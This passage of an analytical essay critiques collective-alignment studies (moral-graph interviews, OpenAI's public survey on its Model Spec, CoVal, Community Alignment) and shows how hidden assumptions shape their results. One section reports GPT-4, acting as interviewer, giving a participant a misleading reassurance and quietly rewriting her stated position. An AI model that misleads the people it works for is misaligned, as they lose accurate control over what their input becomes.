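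In the climber's case, one card might be about leaving the decision to him and another about getting him home alive. Both respondents might think it wiser to help him test his plan against everything that could go wrong. A new card describing this would be more specific than a general principle about respect for choice and concern for life, and the assistant could use it to decide what to do next. But if Tom thinks the assistant should not help with such climbs at all, adopting the new card would mean rejecting his value rather than balancing it with Nadia's.

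Afterwards, 89% of participants agreed that their value had ended up in a fair position in the graph. The researchers also ran two Polis exercises with 300 people each, and the interview participants gave higher ratings than the Polis participants on every relevant question about whether the process was fair and represented them. In an appendix, the researchers describe the 89% as people who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. This is a stronger claim, because someone can think they were treated fairly and still believe they were right. The trial did not change any model's training, so it provides no evidence about how an assistant trained on the graph would behave.

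Klingefjord and colleagues also report that PageRank raised the ranking of values expressed by people with relevant expertise. In 60 interviews, participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion, and they most often expressed the value "Informed Autonomy". It rose in the PageRank results as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. This is one value in one scenario, and opponents of abortion might not accept that these participants are the relevant experts.

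### How much did the interviewer contribute?

The paper prints one full interview, which gives reason for caution. A Christian woman said the girl should not have an abortion because it would be murder. After some questions about her life, GPT-4 drafted a card called "Religious Adherence", under which the chatbot should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She accepted this for Christians but said she could not encourage anyone to follow another religion. GPT-4 told her that the card concerned only her own interactions. She said no again, and it repeated the point. When she answered that she agreed "only with fellow Christians", GPT-4 thanked her and submitted the value.

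The reassurance was misleading, because the graph is supposed to guide a model that serves everybody. The card also dropped the position she started with and the condition she insisted on. In the final graph, the card leads to "Faith-anchored personal growth", which stresses the girl's own relationship with her faith and her conscience. Klingefjord and colleagues present this as a success in getting past ideology. A critic could say that the conflict over abortion disappeared because the interviewer had rewritten one side's position.

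The stories create a similar problem, because the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make each transition look like a plausible gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. They could have tested this by writing two stories for every pair of values, such as one from discipline to curiosity and one from curiosity to discipline, and showing each to half of the participants. If most people in each half called the move they read about wise, the arrow would reflect GPT-4's writing and not the participants' values.

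GPT-4 also decided which pairs people compared. With 85 values there are 3,570 possible pairs, but 500 people reading three stories each give only 1,500 judgments, or at most 15 per arrow on average. Even if 60% of the population would call a move wise, a random group of 15 would lack a majority for that view about a fifth of the time.

Another objection concerns the theory of value in the prompts. Following the philosophers Charles Taylor and Ruth Chang, the researchers treat values as things a person attends to because doing so is part of living well. They exclude rules and political positions, and so exclude the view of someone who believes that the rule "thou shalt not kill" is itself the value. In terms of priors, her view starts with zero probability, so it can't win however many people share it.

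Several of the same researchers have since defended having such a theory. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Full-Stack Alignment* that a designer could ask about infinitely many comparisons, and that nobody can choose a useful few without some idea of what values are. To find out whether a person values integrity, for example, the designer needs to know that a choice between truth and kindness would be revealing. This is a good argument against claims of neutrality. It also means that the theory acts partly as a prior, so people who hold another theory should be able to see what difference it makes. The researchers published the interview prompts, so others could begin by rewriting them to let a card contain a rule and repeating the interviews with a new sample. This would show whether the same values still win.

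### Ranking replies against a company's own rules

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey on whether the public agreed with the company's existing rulebook, the *Model Spec*. About 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English. Instead of reading the *Model Spec*, each person ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects and explained the rankings. A language model wrote three of the replies to represent different opinions about the best answer, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth.

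OpenAI compared people's rankings with its rules by having a reasoning model rank the same replies according to the *Model Spec*. When that model was GPT-5 Thinking, people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement is hard to interpret. The *Model Spec* is open to different readings, and OpenAI notes that the ranking model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it read the rules, so some of the agreement may come from that training and not from the rules. A simple test would be to have the same model rank the replies with no rules, and again with rules that contradict the originals. If agreement stayed near 80%, the figure would be weak evidence about the *Model Spec*. OpenAI recommends repeating the comparison with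 other models, but does not report having done so.

OpenAI then looked for changes that would bring the rules closer to the rankings. In one approach, a reasoning model examined the disagreements, proposed amendments and tested whether they increased agreement. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted proposals, and a model judged whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed points that the automated approach missed, such as the importance people would attach to indirect signs of suicidal intent.

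OpenAI's internal reviewers had the final say. They adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest on principle or because they were not feasible. OpenAI reasonably defends this review by arguing that people who ranked replies to individual requests may not have considered wider social effects, such as what permissive rules would do if someone used the assistant for mass political persuasion. But the reviewers' views about such risks could override any degree of public agreement, and OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. The exercise also focused on preferences that many participants shared, and left disagreement for later research. In the undated *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company says it is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

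### From rankings to reasons

In *CoVal*, a follow-up published in January 2026, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues examine why people ranked the replies as they did. They use criteria that participants in the same survey had rated from −10 (the reply should avoid this) to 10 (the reply should do this). Participants saw six criteria for each request and could write their own. After cleaning, the dataset contained 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria.

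The researchers released a full version, which keeps criteria that contradict each other, and a core version, which reduces each request to about four compatible criteria with high ratings. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted an answer without moral or religious commentary, while one criterion was to include relevant Islamic context. The core version omits both and requires a neutral tone and some mention of gender equality. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

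They tested the criteria on new replies to 140 of the requests, with 685 returning participants and 297 new ones. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring reply in a pair a little over 60% of the time. The full version of the criteria put 75% of pairs in the same order as the group's combined ranking, and the core version put 76%. The criteria therefore carry over to new replies and new people, but they predict the group's preferences better than an individual's.

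Scoring by the full version involves another choice that works like a prior. Each criterion counts for

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

A criterion that one person wrote and rated 10 has a weight of 10. One that 16 people rated 5 on average also has a weight of 10, because the researchers multiply the average rating by the fourth root of 16, which is 2. If they had used the square root, the second criterion would have counted twice as much as the first. A statistician who expected most high ratings from a single person to be unrepresentative would prefer the square root, or would pull single-person ratings towards the average. Someone worried about minorities might prefer the fourth root.

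Hitzig and colleagues compared the results of their two versions, a check that few of these exercises report. The versions put about 90% of pairs of replies in the same order, so discarding the conflicting criteria made little difference to how these particular replies ranked. But both versions came from the same respondents and requests, so the comparison can't show what a different sample would have wanted.

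### Replies that nobody was shown

In all surveys of this type, people can choose only from the replies they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence of how much this matters. The team, mostly at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as one for travel recommendations, and chose from four replies to each. For most requests, the researchers had written the replies to differ along one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression.

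People in every country varied widely on both dimensions. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models, whose English replies were almost all secular and favoured self-expression. Only 41% of participants fell within the range of these replies.

Developers usually collect preferences by randomly sampling several replies from a model and asking people which is best. When the researchers did this with sets of four replies, only 15% of the sets contained a traditional reply, on average across models. A respondent with traditional values who judged 20 sets could therefore choose a traditional reply in only about three of them. Because she rarely had that option, a designer studying her choices might wrongly conclude that she had no strong view about tradition.

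Zhang and colleagues solved this by asking a model to write four replies at once that represent diverse values. The share of sets with a traditional reply rose to 60%, and the share with a security-minded one rose from 30% to 53%. They then tried four standard ways of adapting a model to a given set of values. All four struggled when the training replies came from ordinary sampling, even from 21 different models, and did much better with the deliberately varied replies. By changing the list of replies, the researchers directly tested an unstated prior and found that the list determined which values a model could learn.

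They used the new method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. The dataset doesn't combine people's preferences into one set of rules, so anyone who trains a model on it still has to choose how to do that. The method's range of replies also depends on what a language model treats as diverse. Asked about the climber, the model might write replies that encourage, warn and refuse, but none that asks who would have to rescue him.

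Later users of the data make further choices. *PLURAL* (2026), which presents another cross-country dataset, compares its data with Community Alignment using only the requests that participants wrote themselves, on the grounds that the prewritten ones may not bring out people's values. That left 53,988 rows of Community Alignment for India and 32,648 for Brazil, against about 18,000 for each country in PLURAL. But Zhang and colleagues had found large differences in values even in answers to everyday requests. Someone who thinks those answers reveal people's values would keep more of the data and might train a different model for India.

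### Which results would survive other assumptions?

None of these exercises reports rerunning the analysis under each faction's assumptions to see which conclusions remain, the test that people who dispute the assumptions would most want. For some assumptions this would take an afternoon. Suppose a Polis exercise about dangerous sports produces the following votes, with 65% of participants in group A and 35% in group B. The organisers use the cut-off from the public constitution. Nadia would include any principle that 80% of all participants support. Tom thinks group B contains more of the people who carry out rescues, so he would weight the groups equally before applying the 80% rule.

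| The assistant should... | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Organisers' score (needs 0.723) | Nadia's figure (needs 80%) | Tom's figure (needs 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| describe the dangers accurately | 96% | 92% | 0.88, included | 95%, included | 94%, included |
| respect an adult's decision to take a legal risk | 92% | 76% | 0.70, left out | 86%, included | 84%, included |
| try to talk people out of extreme risks | 66% | 96% | 0.63, left out | 77%, left out | 81%, included |

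Only the principle about accurate information passes under all three ways of counting votes. The organisers could adopt it and report that whether the other two pass depends on the counting method. Nadia and Tom both include the second principle, so only the organisers' own cut-off excludes it.

The same approach would work for the number of opinion groups, the weights on criteria and the decision to drop particular statements, provided that the organisers publish the votes on statements they removed. But if a critic objects to the seed statements, the replies on offer, the interviewer's prompts or the people left out of the sample, someone has to collect new data. The organisers wouldn't need to repeat the whole exercise. They could let each faction write its own seed statements or replies, randomly assign participants to one version, and have everyone vote on the same final list. They would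 have to survey people missing from the sample, such as Americans who had never heard of ChatGPT.
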